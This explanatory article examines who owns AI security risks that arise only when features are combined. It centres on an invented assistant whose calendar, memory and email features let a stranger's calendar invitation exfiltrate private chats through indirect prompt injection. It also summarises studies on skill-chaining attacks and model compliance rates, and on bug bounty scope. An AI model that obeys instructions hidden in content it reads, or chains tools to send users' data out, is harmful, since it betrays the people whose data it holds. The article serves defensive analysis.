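# Who owns risks that arise only when intended AI product features are combined

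## What a compositional risk is and who might own it

A compositional risk is one that exists when product features are used together but not when any of them is used alone. Engineers know this pattern from many kinds of complex system. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that such systems often fail when "independently safe features conflict", even though no component is faulty.

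AI products are prone to these risks because, besides answering questions, they now read a user's files and messages, keep notes on earlier conversations and act inside other programs. Usually a developer trains the model, a product team builds an application around it, outside programmers write add-ons, and the customer chooses the settings. If the combination causes harm, each party can point to a part that worked as intended, and it may be unclear who should have prevented the harm or who should deal with it afterwards.

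### An invented assistant

Suppose a small firm gives its staff an AI assistant. The assistant reads the user's shared calendar to prepare her for meetings. It remembers past chats, so she doesn't have to explain her projects again every morning. It also sends email for her, to confirm a time or forward a document. These features are useful, and the maker intends all of them.

The calendar accepts invitations from anyone who knows the user's address. A stranger sends one and puts instructions for the assistant in the description field. When the user later asks for help preparing for the day, the assistant reads the event and treats the stranger's instructions as part of her request. It looks up what she told it in earlier chats, such as details of a salary dispute and a medical question, and emails this to the stranger, but shows the user only a summary of her meetings.

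The calendar, memory and email features all worked as intended, and the leak required all three. The stranger reached the assistant through the calendar, and the assistant had past chats in memory and could send them by email.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described the general form of this danger as a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. In the invented case, each feature supplies one of these ingredients, but most real products are not so neatly divided. A calendar is itself private, so the calendar and email features alone would let the stranger obtain the user's other appointments. Willison also describes an add-on for the code-hosting site GitHub that contained all three ingredients, since it could read public reports that anyone can file, read private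 code and publish changes. Whether the add-on is one feature or three, and therefore whether its risk is compositional, depends on how finely one counts. Counting by capability (what the software can read, and where it can write) gives a more consistent answer than counting by what the user installed.

Researchers have found flaws similar to the invented case in real products. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* mentions a January 2026 finding by the security firm Miggo that outsiders could use calendar invitations to extract private data through Google's Gemini. In July 2026, Willison described in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* how Ayush Paul got the chat version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to leak a user's name, home city and employer. The attack needed only two features. Claude's memory held the details, and its tool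 for opening web pages both brought in the hostile text and sent the details out.

### Terms for the attack and for reporting it

The invented assistant is an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools. At each step the model chooses a tool, the surrounding software runs it, and the model receives the result before choosing again. Text from a calendar can therefore influence a later decision to send an email. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its guidance, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, though most accounts include some independent planning and action over several steps.

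A connector is an add-on that gives an AI product access to another service or to the user's computer. The assistant needs one for the calendar and one for email. A skill is an add-on that bundles instructions and scripts to give an agent a new ability.

Many connectors rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects models to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it about a year later to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). The MCP documentation compares the protocol to a USB-C port and gives an agent with access to Google Calendar as its first example of use. By July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A shared standard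 makes it easy to combine tools from different sources, including tools that nobody has tested together.

In indirect prompt injection, a model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them, as with the stranger's invitation. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive the user's request and the calendar entry as one sequence of text. Willison argues that they cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. In the invented case, the result is data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of private data to an outsider. If the assistant also had a connector for running programs on the user's computer, the same invitation might let an outsider run programs there, which is called remote code execution.

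Other terms matter once someone finds the problem. A threat model is a maker's statement of which assets it undertakes to protect, and against which attackers and failures. Security staff also use "threat modelling" to mean working out how an attacker might get in. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reports of flaws that fall within its published rules. Its scope is the published list of products and flaw types it accepts or rejects.

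A CVE is a public identifier for a recognised software vulnerability. *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the CVE list as a dictionary of vulnerabilities in specific code bases, and the CVE Program's *About CVE* says each vulnerability has one record. The invented leak is hard to fit into this scheme because it runs through several pieces of code, none of which contains an obvious error. CVSS is a standard score from 0 to 10 for the severity of a vulnerability, but a high score does not determine who must act. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic declined to fix a route from a calendar event to remote code execution because it fell outside the company's threat model, although the people who found it had scored it 10.0.

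### Three ways to sort the same incident

AI companies broadly sort reported problems into three categories, and the hypothetical leak fits all of them. They call a problem a model failure when they attribute the harm to what the trained model decided or produced, and a product design flaw when they attribute it to the software, defaults and permissions around the model. The third category, user configuration, covers the settings, add-ons and permissions that the user or their organisation chose.

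Viewed as a model failure, it is a lapse of judgement. A competent secretary who found a stranger's note in the diary asking for the employer's private conversations would ignore it, but the model complied. The natural remedy is better training, and there is some evidence that models have become harder to fool. Willison reports that in a summer 2026 evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models working in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. However, the models ran in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions, so the result does not show how much of the protection came from the models rather than the software around them.

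Even specialists find that boundary hard to draw. Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison first filed it under prompt injection. A reader objected that the model had not followed any malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed that the problem was in the environment where the agent was working.

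The leak can be seen as a product design flaw because the product team could have prevented it without changing the model. The application could hold back any email to an address the user has never written to. It could also keep remembered chats out of any session in which the model has read text from a stranger. Doshi and colleagues propose controls of this kind. Software independent of the agent checks every tool call and blocks private data from flowing to any tool that sends data outside the system, even when the model makes a mistake.

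Past repairs give this reading some support. Willison listed more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of exfiltration, and noted that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. After Paul's finding, Anthropic similarly stopped its web tool from following links inside pages the tool had already fetched. The vendors had generally combined the features themselves in these cases, so the argument is weaker where a customer has added connectors the vendor didn't choose.

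That leaves user configuration, since the user or her employer connected the calendar, left memory on and let the assistant send email without asking first. Changing any one of these settings would have prevented the leak. Willison writes that once people mix tools themselves, "there's nothing those vendors can do to protect you". That is a reason to take this reading seriously, though he means it as a warning to users and not as an excuse for vendors.

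It is less clear how far a user's permission shows that she accepted the risk. Willison describes a study, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode over human approval at the time, so it had an interest in the figure, but the result does suggest that a click on "allow" is poor evidence that someone has weighed the danger. The user of the invented assistant would have had even less warning, because each permission she granted was reasonable by itself and no screen showed her what they allowed in combination.

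No one can choose between these readings from the facts of the incident alone, because each describes something the leak depended on. But the choice affects what happens next. If the company classifies the leak as a model failure, the report will probably go to the people who train the model, who may add it to a long list of imperfect behaviours. If the company classifies it as a design flaw, security engineers can fix it by changing the code. If the company attributes it to user configuration, the report may lead only to a line of advice to customers.

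### What it means to own a risk

The word "own" covers at least four different responsibilities, and people who disagree about ownership may have different ones in mind.

One duty is to look for the risk before it harms anyone. Developers of the most capable models accept part of this duty in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from those models, but a leak from one person's account would probably not count as severe. IMDA assigns regular threat modelling and simulated attacks to the cybersecurity team of the organisation that deploys the agent. It also recommends "taint tracing", or mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. For the invented assistant, this would reveal a path from a stranger's invitation to an outgoing email before anyone had sent either.

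Another responsibility is accepting reports. A researcher who discovers the leak needs somebody to report it to, and the makers of the calendar connector, the email connector and the assistant may each run a reporting programme that covers only their own software. Fixing the problem is a separate responsibility, and so is paying for harm to the user or to other people she discussed in her chats.

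In practice, a company may carry out one of these duties without the others. Anthropic fixed the flaw that Paul reported but paid no bounty, saying its own staff had already identified it. Willison also recounts that Håkon Måløy told Microsoft about hidden instructions that could copy themselves from one Word document to the next through its Copilot assistant. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the report, but at the end of July 2026 there was still no fix that covered the whole class of attack. Neither company's response settles who would compensate a user whose data had leaked or whose documents had changed.

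### The candidate owners

The five main candidates are the model developer, the product team, the add-on author, the deploying organisation and the user. They correspond closely to IMDA's chain of suppliers and customers, which runs from model developers, system providers and tooling providers to deploying organisations and end users. In the invented case, each candidate could have done something about the leak, and each has an argument for leaving it to somebody else.

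| Candidate | Part in the invented case | Change that could stop the leak | Likely ground for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model that took the stranger's text for a request | Train the model to disregard instructions in calendar entries | Others chose the tools and permissions |
| Product team | Built the application, its memory and its defaults | Require approval for email to a new address | Every feature works as documented |
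| Add-on author | Wrote the calendar or email connector | Label text from outside senders, so that the application can block it | The connector did what the assistant requested |
| Deploying organisation | Bought the assistant and set permissions for staff | Keep outside invitations away from the assistant | It relied on the product as sold |
| User | Left memory on and asked for the summary | Switch off memory or email | She never saw the text of the invitation |

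One company may occupy several of these rows. Anthropic trains Claude and also builds applications on it, so a problem that is judged not to be a model failure can still fall to Anthropic's product team. The roles can also divide further. In its May 2026 framework update, Singapore distinguished the responsibilities of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

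IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It advises those organisations to specify outside suppliers' obligations in their contracts, and to reconsider the deployment where gaps remain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity bodies from five countries, likewise recommends that policies define "legal accountability and risk ownership". Two of its scenarios show why this is difficult. In one, agents rely on one another's output and act without supervision, so failures spread through the system without a single bug that explains them. In the other, several agents share a task such as approving payments, and it becomes hard to determine which component or design choice caused an error.

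Ownership is hard to assign partly because the candidates know different things. The developer of the calendar connector may not know that the assistant has a memory. The product team knows its own features but cannot foresee every connector that customers will add. The firm and its employee can list everything they switched on, but they may be unable to test what the combination allows. The firm can also name an owner for the risk in an internal policy, but that policy cannot oblige a supplier to fix it.

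## How features that are safe alone become unsafe together

### Older results from telephones and secure computers

Telephone engineers met this problem decades before AI assistants existed. In the 1960s, computer-controlled switches made optional features such as call forwarding possible, and customers could subscribe to them in any combination. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, calls it a feature interaction when features change how another feature affects the whole system.

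In one of Zave's examples, Carol blocks all calls from Alice, while Bob forwards all his calls to Carol. The forwarding feature replaces the caller's number with Bob's, because Bob is responsible for that part of the call. When Alice calls Bob, the call reaches Carol's phone with Bob's number on it, so the blocking feature lets it through. Both features work as designed, yet Carol receives a call she has refused. She has no way of knowing that Bob forwards his calls to her, and he has no reason to think about whom she blocks.

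In another of Zave's examples, Bob writes to Alice under an alias, using a service that forwards her replies to his real address. When he goes on holiday, his automatic reply goes to her from that address and reveals who he is.

Zave also argues that many interactions are good, and that the line between good and bad is often subjective. One good interaction is a personal directory replacing an incoming number with a friend's name. Engineers therefore have to find the interactions and then decide which ones they want, because they can't solve the problem by forbidding features to affect one another.

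Security researchers found a related failure in computers built to keep secrets. Such a computer serves "High" users, who may see secret data, and "Low" users, who may not. It has a property called non-interference if nothing the High users do affects what the Low users can see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting systems that each have this property can produce a combined system that lacks it.

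Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, illustrates this kind of failure with a small encryption device. It takes two secret inputs, H1 and H2, and generates a random stream of bits, R. Its public output is

L = H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ R

where ⊕ is addition of bits in which two equal bits cancel out. The device also sends R to a secret output, H3. Anyone who sees only L learns nothing about the inputs, because R is random. Now suppose an installer runs a cable from H3 back to H2. The second input becomes R, so L = H1 ⊕ R ⊕ R = H1, and the public output carries the first secret in plain form. The cable joined one secret socket to another, which looks harmless, and the device itself is unchanged.

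The problem in this example comes from feedback, where a system's output returns as its input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without feedback preserves non-interference. They also gave a method of connecting systems with feedback that preserves it. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, similarly found that running systems side by side or in a one-way chain generally preserves a wider family of security properties, while feedback generally does not.

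Some properties still hold when systems are combined. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described one called restrictiveness, which a group of connected systems has whenever each member has it. Designers can therefore build a safe system from safe parts if they check the right property. Such theorems apply to precisely specified machines, and language models are not precisely specified. Agents also depend on feedback, because every tool result goes back to the model.

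Certification had the same problem. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense limited the range of secrecy levels one computer could handle, according to how thoroughly evaluators had checked it. One approved system might handle Unclassified to Secret material, and another Secret to Top Secret. Anderson explains that connecting the two at the Secret level created a path between Top Secret and Unclassified, a wider range than the rules allowed for any single system, even though each system stayed within its own limits.

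### The general form

A simple version of the problem needs only sets. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the capabilities that each feature supplies, and let F be a combination of capabilities that a policy forbids. The risk is compositional when two conditions hold:

- no single Cᵢ contains all of F
- the union C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ, meaning everything the features supply between them, does contain all of F.

For the calendar assistant, the unsafe combination might be reading text from strangers, reading past chats and sending messages outside the firm. The calendar, memory and email features each provide one of these abilities, so the assistant has the unsafe combination only when it has all three features.

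The answer depends on how the policy describes capabilities. If F refers to private data in general, the calendar and email features complete it without the memory feature. If the email feature also reads incoming mail, it violates the policy on its own. Willison points out that an inbox is an ideal source of hostile text because an attacker can write to it. The same product can therefore have a compositional risk under one policy and a faulty feature under another, so a vendor and a researcher can disagree without disputing any facts.

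The set description also cannot show that one feature has disabled another's safeguard. It takes the union of the features' capabilities, so adding a feature can never make a system safer. In the case of Carol's phone, however, call forwarding defeated a protection. AI products have protective features too, such as a prompt that asks the user before an email goes out, and another feature could disable them.

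### Spera's theorem

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not. In Spera's formal model, each rule makes a further capability available once all of the rule's conditions are present. A set is safe if applying the rules until nothing new appears never produces a forbidden capability.

The smallest case has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, which gives f to any system that has both u₁ and u₂. The policy forbids f. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ gains nothing new, but a system with both gains f. In the calendar assistant, leaving the stranger aside, u₁ could be access to past chats, u₂ the power to email anyone, and f the power to email past chats to anyone. The example needs three capabilities because the two ingredients and the forbidden result must all be different.

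Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph, where an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is sufficient for the second. Such a graph can't correctly show two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, that produce a dangerous capability f only when combined. An arrow from either one to f wrongly marks a harmless capability as dangerous, while leaving out both arrows makes the pair look safe. More generally, every path in the graph starts at a single capability, so anything that two sets of capabilities can reach together, one of them can already reach alone. Spera accepts that an engineer could add an artificial node meaning "u₁ and u₂ are both present", but the engineer must then already know that the combination matters.

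The limitation comes from using one-to-one links between capabilities. A check that combines what two features supply and compares the total with F avoids this limitation and would catch Spera's smallest case.

The theorem is arguably close to trivial. Its proof needs only three capabilities and a few lines, and Spera concedes that the underlying observation is not new. Logicians knew it from systems of if-then rules, and security specialists have studied attacks that combine privileges for decades. Spera replies that the simplicity is a strength. Because the failure arises under such simple conditions, more sophisticated checks on individual components cannot remove it, and anyone who approves components separately and then combines them has no guarantee that the result is safe.

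The objection is mathematically correct, but the practical point stands because people still approve AI add-ons one at a time. Spera's conclusion is still too broad, since a check on individual components can guarantee a safe whole if it is stricter than the policy for the whole. A firm that permits no add-on to send data outside will never complete the forbidden combination, whatever else its staff install, though its assistant can no longer email customers. Checking the parts for restrictiveness also gives a guarantee. The common practice of testing each part against the same policy as the complete system fails. The theorem doesn't establish how often dangerous combinations occur.

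### The lethal trifecta as an informal policy

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a policy of this form. A theft requires all three of its elements: private data worth taking, untrusted content through which the attacker can give the agent instructions, and outside communication to send the data out.

The three elements are broad, so applying them takes judgement. Outside communication is especially easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can request a web address as outside communication, including one that loads an image or only shows a link for the user to click, because the address can contain stolen data. A tool that appears only to read may therefore also be able to send data out.

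The policy does not depend on how well the model behaves. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security, and advises users to avoid combining all three features. That advice would rule out the calendar assistant and many other useful products. It also covers only data theft. A stranger can persuade an agent to delete the user's files without access to private data or a way to send it out. The trifecta works better as a warning that a set of features needs attention than as a complete definition of what is unsafe.

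### How often safe skills form risky pairs

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how common such combinations are on ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills. They tried to download all 5,128 entries their software found there and obtained 1,520. Most of the failures they could trace came from faults in their download software, but they could not show that the missing skills resembled the ones they obtained.

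The measurement system SkillReact searches each skill's code and description for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to outside servers, then compares the results with ten forbidden patterns. It counts a skill as "safe" only in the sense that the skill doesn't complete a pattern by itself. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 completed at least one pattern and 651 counted as safe.

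Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs. SkillReact flagged 47,075 (22.25%) because the two skills together completed a pattern. A typical flagged pair combines an expense tracker that reads files with a productivity tool that contacts a server. When the researchers disabled the detector for outgoing connections, the flagged rate fell by 92%, so the result depends heavily on how many skills use the network.

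| Forbidden pattern | Capabilities that complete it | Flagged pairs | Judged real, out of 20 checked |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Data exfiltration | Read files; connect out | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment settings; connect out | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Access credentials; connect out | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Access credentials; read files; connect out | 6,996 | 5 |
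| System reconnaissance | Read system information; connect out | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment settings; start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files; start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Connect out; write files; start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Access credentials; connect out; start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Accept incoming connections; start programs | 56 | 1 |

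Wang and colleagues use "lethal trifecta" for a different pattern from Willison's. They divide private data into credentials and files, and leave out untrusted content, which they treat as a way of delivering an attack.

The 22.25% is an upper estimate because the software is designed to flag too much rather than too little. It checks descriptions as well as code, so a skill described as "no API keys needed" may be flagged for handling credentials. To estimate how many flags were justified, the researchers sampled 20 flagged examples of each pattern, 200 in all. Two AI models judged every example, then a human reviewed their verdicts and accepted 39 of the examples as real risks. After weighting each pattern by how often it occurred, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the flags identified real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

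The 22.25% is a share of pairs, with each pair counted once however many patterns it completes, while the 18.2% is a share of pair-pattern hits. For example, two skills that together complete data exfiltration, credential theft and the lethal trifecta count as one flagged pair but three hits. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits, and 18.2% of those hits is about 14,356.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4.05% of all pairs are risky by multiplying the percentages. This assumes that when a pair has several hits, they are all real or all false. Without that assumption, they can conclude only that there are no more risky pairs than real hits. If each of the 14,356 hits belonged to a different pair, 6.78% of pairs would be risky. If real hits cluster in the same pairs, the share is lower, possibly below 4.05%.

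The audit was also small and not very independent. One person reviewed the examples after seeing both models' verdicts. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 examples and the reviewer upheld their verdict every time, so human judgement affected only the other 41. Data exfiltration makes up 43% of all hits, yet its estimate depends on two positive verdicts out of 20. One more would have raised the overall figure by about two percentage points. The study gives good evidence that checking skills one at a time misses thousands of risky combinations in this registry, but much weaker evidence of the exact number.

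Larger combinations are harder to survey. The same 651 skills form about 45.8 million groups of three, 216 times the number of pairs, and about 7.4 billion groups of four. Checking triples against SkillReact's present patterns would identify no additional risky groups, because every three-capability pattern in the table contains a two-capability pattern that would already flag a pair. But under Willison's version of the trifecta, three skills could supply one element each without any two of them violating the policy. Software can add up the capabilities of one user's installed skills almost instantly, but people cannot review millions of possible groups to decide which flags are real.

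### Whether models act on the combination

A forbidden combination does harm only if the agent uses it. In April and May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models would do so. In the first set of trials, the researchers described capabilities in outline and tried to get the models to pursue a forbidden goal. The models issued a forbidden tool call in 17 of 81 trials. Hidden instructions failed in all 27 trials that used them, so all 17 forbidden calls followed a request from the user.

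The next trials used the text of real skills and the dropper pattern, in which an agent downloads a program, saves it and runs it. The researchers tested 13 pairs of skills, each including the same popular note-taking skill, and asked for the action directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in all 39 trials, although in three it issued only the download. The researchers then repeated the test nine times per model with cleaner settings. Haiku issued the whole sequence every time, Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six models from other developers also varied, with the most compliant complying fully in all nine trials and the least compliant in one. The researchers gave these six models no working tools, so their results came from written replies.

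Because these differences could not show that the combination of skills caused anything, the researchers kept the request the same and changed only the skills described to the six other models. The models complied most often with no skills, in 17 of 18 trials. They complied in 12 with the note-taking skill alone, 11 with its partner alone, 12 with an unrelated pair and 11 with the supposedly dangerous pair.

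Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination determines what an agent can do, while the model determines whether it does it. Their trials support the claim about the model better than the claim about the combination, because installing a skill changed the text the model received but never what it could do. The Claude models always had a tool for running commands, which could download and start a program without any skill, and the other models could not run anything.

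It is reasonable to blame the model in these trials, because it complied with an openly dangerous request whether or not the risky pair was present. The calendar assistant is different because its email feature supplies the means of sending data out. If the product team removed that feature, a model that still tried to follow the stranger's instructions would have no way to send the chats. The control also didn't include a stranger, since the dangerous request came straight from the user. A company therefore could not fairly use this result to argue that its choice of features had nothing to do with a leak.

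The same skills were dangerous with Haiku and harmless with Sonnet under the conditions tested. This matters for ownership because a product team that relies on a model's refusals may change its customers' risk by switching models, even if it changes no feature or setting. A skill's developer has no control over that choice and may never hear of it.

### Chains of skills and hidden instructions

*CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which the agent itself assembles a dangerous sequence of skills during ordinary work. A "source" skill reads something sensitive, an optional "bridge" skill reformats it, and a "terminal" skill sends it out or causes some other harmful effect. In the paper's main example, one skill reads configuration files containing database passwords, another turns them into an audit report, and a third emails the report to an outsider. The attack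 starts with hidden instructions on a web page, which are worded as a normal business task and name none of the skills.

The researchers created 380 tasks from 76 professional roles and five kinds of threat, including data exfiltration and privilege escalation. Each task has a clean version, one with instructions that name the skills, and one with instructions that only describe the work, for a total of 1,140 records. The skills were all among the thousand most downloaded on ClawHub and had passed the platform's safety audit.

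An AI judge examined what the agent did, and the researchers checked the judge's decisions by hand. They counted a chain as formed only if the same sensitive material passed through every skill in it, and an attack as successful if the last skill also carried out the harmful step. The table gives results for the harder version, in which the attacker doesn't know which skills the victim has installed. The agents ran on two open-source platforms, Nanobot and OpenClaw.

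| Model | Nanobot: chain formed | Nanobot: attack succeeded | OpenClaw: chain formed | OpenClaw: attack succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.8% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.3% | 25.4% | 39.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.1% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 45.8% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 44.3% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 34.5% |

Data exfiltration with DeepSeek-V4 on OpenClaw had the highest success rate for any single type of threat, at 71.1%. The researchers also tested hidden instructions that named the skills, using DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot. Chains formed in up to 83.3% of those cases, and attacks succeeded in up to 59.7%. The model matters, since GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rates on both platforms. The software around the model also matters, since Gemini formed chains less often on OpenClaw than on Nanobot but completed more attacks on OpenClaw.

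Liu and colleagues also tested three scanners that inspect skills one at a time. Without a scanner, chains formed in 63.2% of cases. Removing every skill that a scanner flagged lowered the rate to between 31.6% and 40.8%, depending on the scanner. They stress that at least half of the problem remained. But the drop suggests that some skills in these chains looked suspicious individually, even though ClawHub had approved them. Better checks on single skills would apparently prevent some of the attacks that the study attributes to composition.

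In a separate test with DeepSeek-V4, adding a bridge between two skills raised the average attack success rate from 35.2% to 55.4%. The researchers think this middle step makes the handover look like routine work. Success then fell as chains grew longer, to 21.8% with six skills, because each extra step gave the agent another chance to fail. If this holds for other models, people looking for dangerous chains could reasonably start with short ones.

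Liu and colleagues argue that the combination of skills is the root cause of the attack and that hidden instructions only deliver it. Their experiment doesn't establish this because it lacks a control like SkillReact's. They didn't test whether the data still leaked when agents received the same instructions with no skills installed, or with unrelated ones. An agent that can run commands might have sent the data another way.

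The two studies' headline rates are not comparable. SkillReact's 22.25% is measured across all possible pairs of the skills that passed, including some that users may never install together. CompoSkill's 71.1% is measured across attempted attacks on tasks that the researchers designed around dangerous chains. SkillReact checks only whether the capabilities are present, while CompoSkill checks that data moved from one skill to the next. CompoSkill's chains can be longer, but each link joins one skill to one other, so they cannot represent a step that needs the outputs of two skills at once, which is the kind of joint condition in Spera's theorem.

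SkillReact and CompoSkill also appear to conflict on hidden instructions. These failed in all 27 attempts in SkillReact's first trials and in 17 later attempts that placed them in a file, but they often succeeded in CompoSkill. The studies used different models, and CompoSkill disguised the harmful steps as office work. Either difference could explain the gap, and finding out which one does would require running CompoSkill's tasks on the Claude models that SkillReact used.

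Wang and colleagues had no obvious party to report their findings to. Each skill in a risky pair had passed their policy on its own, and the danger arose only when software let the two skills work together. They therefore described the problem as a pattern across the whole registry, for which "there is no one vendor patch to coordinate".

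## What bug bounty rules accept and exclude

Unlike Wang and colleagues, someone who finds the calendar leak in one company's assistant can usually report it, because most large AI companies run a reporting programme. These programmes' rules are useful evidence about ownership because a company writes them before it knows which flaws will be found. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies keep wide discretion over individual cases and may fix a flaw they refuse to pay for.

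### The path of a report

Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated in November 2026, describe a typical review process. A researcher submits a report through an online portal and receives a confirmation by email. Case managers and engineers try to reproduce the flaw, then assess its severity and its effect on security, which typically takes two weeks. A bounty team then decides whether to pay for the report. A researcher who disagrees with the decision has 30 days to request one further review, whose result is final.

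A report of a flaw that spans several features can fail at any stage of the bounty process. At submission, Microsoft asks for the type of issue, the product that contains the bug and steps that reproduce it on a fresh install. The person who found the calendar leak can't name a single faulty component, and a fresh install has no connected calendar or old chats. She can list the calendar and chats as special configuration, but the company may later use that list to argue that the user's configuration caused the leak.

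Next, a reviewer checks whether the report is in scope. A reviewer who considers the calendar, memory and email features separately will find that each behaves as documented. If an outside programmer wrote one of the features, the reviewer may refer the report to that programmer, who can refer it back.

In triage, staff reproduce the flaw, discard duplicate reports and find a team to deal with it. They send an ordinary bug to the team that maintains the faulty code, but any of three teams could stop the calendar leak, so each can reasonably ask why another team doesn't.

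Flaws must also be severe enough to qualify. Microsoft's standard awards cover only flaws that it rates critical or important and that let an attacker gain privileges, obtain information, run programs remotely or pose as someone else. The calendar leak discloses information, but its rating would depend on whether staff scored the whole chain or one feature in it. An out-of-scope flaw does not qualify even with a high score, as with the route through Claude Desktop Extensions that its finders scored 10.0.

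Even when a company accepts a report, it may not fix the problem quickly. Microsoft sometimes pays before it releases a fix, and warns researchers not to take payment as a sign that the fix is complete.

These programmes are also under strain. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source programme after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Anthropic's public bug bounty rules, issued in May 2026, require a working demonstration and let the company close theoretical reports that come from scanners or AI. Microsoft may suspend people who submit many reports without checking them.

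Such rules are a reasonable way to prevent wasted work, but they exclude the kind of evidence that Wang and colleagues collected without attacking a live product. To meet the rules, a researcher would have to choose one risky pair of skills and build a working attack on a particular product.

### Which AI flaws vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of 264 AI vendors' reporting policies, provides the broadest evidence on scope. The researchers took the vendors from product lists published by the research firm Gartner, then searched bug bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites for each vendor's policy. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI in their policies.

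A company may accept reports of flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run programs, even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. But a researcher who reads such a policy can't tell in advance whether the company will accept her report.

In the policies that mentioned AI, Piao and colleagues counted 140 cases in which a vendor placed a type of flaw in or out of scope. The shares below come from those counts, because the paper contains conflicting percentages for harmful output and hallucination.

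| How the policy defines the flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **By the security goal it violates** | **29** | **3** | **91%** |
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Authentication | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| **By the attack on the model** | **40** | **18** | **69%** |
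| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Inference (deducing what the training data held) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Adversarial example (input designed to cause an error) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
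| **By what an AI feature produces** | **25** | **25** | **50%** |
| Policy violations | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Others | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors most consistently accept flaws defined by a violated security goal, such as keeping one person's data from another. They less often accept flaws defined by an attack on the model or by the model's output. Jailbreaking accounts for much of the gap between violated security goals and attacks on the model. Without it, vendors accept 37 of 47 such attacks, or 79%.

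Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors judge flaws by their outcomes. If a flaw leaks sensitive data, the vendor should pay to fix it whether the attacker used a database command or a prompt injection. On this view, existing rules already cover many AI flaws, and vendors exclude mainly the harms that security teams never committed to preventing, such as false or offensive text.

A researcher could report the calendar leak under several rows of the table: unauthorised data access (100%), information disclosure (78%), prompt injection (71%) or harmful output (45%). It would be better to start the report with what the stranger obtained and describe the model's mistake later.

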